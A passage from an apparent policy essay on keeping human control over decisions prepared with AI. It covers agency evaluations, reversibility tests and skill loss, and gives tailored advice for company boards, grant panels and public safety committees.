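RAND's proposal for *agency evaluations* fits the problem better. Developers already test the capabilities and safety of AI systems. Moon and Boudreaux want researchers to also measure whether the systems influence outcomes or shape which alternatives reach people. A benchmark could give a system 100 archives and count how often it leaves out the option an informed group would have chosen. The results would help a company choose a product, but they wouldn't show whether the packaging board's own papers left out such an option, because those papers also depend on the prompt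 and on which folders were uploaded.

They also recommend tracking coalitions over time and testing *reversibility*, meaning whether an organisation could go back to human decision-making if it had to. The packaging board would report 35 all-human coalitions every year, so it would learn nothing about its papers from the tracking. A reversibility test is more promising. Once a year, staff could prepare one medium-sized paper without AI while the company records how long it takes and what they miss. If the job takes three weeks one year and five the next, the company is losing a skill it may need when a supplier withdraws its product or raises the price.

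A board that judges its staff's skills by the quality of their AI-assisted papers could miss a decline in those skills entirely. A mathematical model by Acemoglu and colleagues (2026) suggests why. In the model, accurate AI advice improves decisions today but gives people less reason to learn. If the advice is accurate enough, the general knowledge that people share can eventually disappear, even while the advice each person gets remains good. The model describes a whole economy and uses no company data, so it can't show how quickly a deal team would forget how to read contracts.

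### A board, a grant panel and a safety committee

The three views lead to different advice, and the advice also depends on what the group does.

| | Company board | Grant panel | Public safety committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control passes to whoever prepares the choice | Someone outside the deal team lists options before the AI system does | Panellists can call back proposals that staff or software removed | Another body, besides the police, submits evidence and options |
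| Existing duties are enough | A named executive signs the paper and states what she checked | Reviewers may not use AI to judge proposals, and the funder removes reviews that break the rule | A named officer answers for each factual claim |
| AI can give members more control | Every director can search the whole archive | An AI system collects each reviewer's distinct points | Members use AI to check claims against public records |

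A company board can follow all three pieces of advice at once. Its executives already face penalties for withholding information, so the most valuable additions are probably the independent option list and access to the archive. For an £80 million purchase, preparing the list might take a day. Access may take more work, because the company must negotiate it with the seller and keep seven more users from leaking confidential contracts.

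The advice conflicts for grant panels, because a rule against letting AI summarise or evaluate applications could also stop reviewers using a tool that brings out what each of them knows. The funder could run the tool after reviewers submit their scores, and give it only the reviews. Each reviewer would still have judged the proposals alone, and the panel would see all six merits of proposal A in the earlier example. UKRI could test this on past rounds before using it on live ones.

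A public safety committee has much less time. Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group decided on the Maccabi ban six days after the police commander's letter, so a rule that takes three weeks would be useless to it. Attaching a source to every factual claim could have exposed the invented West Ham match within minutes, but it would have done little to reveal what the police left out. The most important rule for a committee that depends on one agency for nearly all its evidence is to hear from someone else before it decides, even if only in a single phone call.
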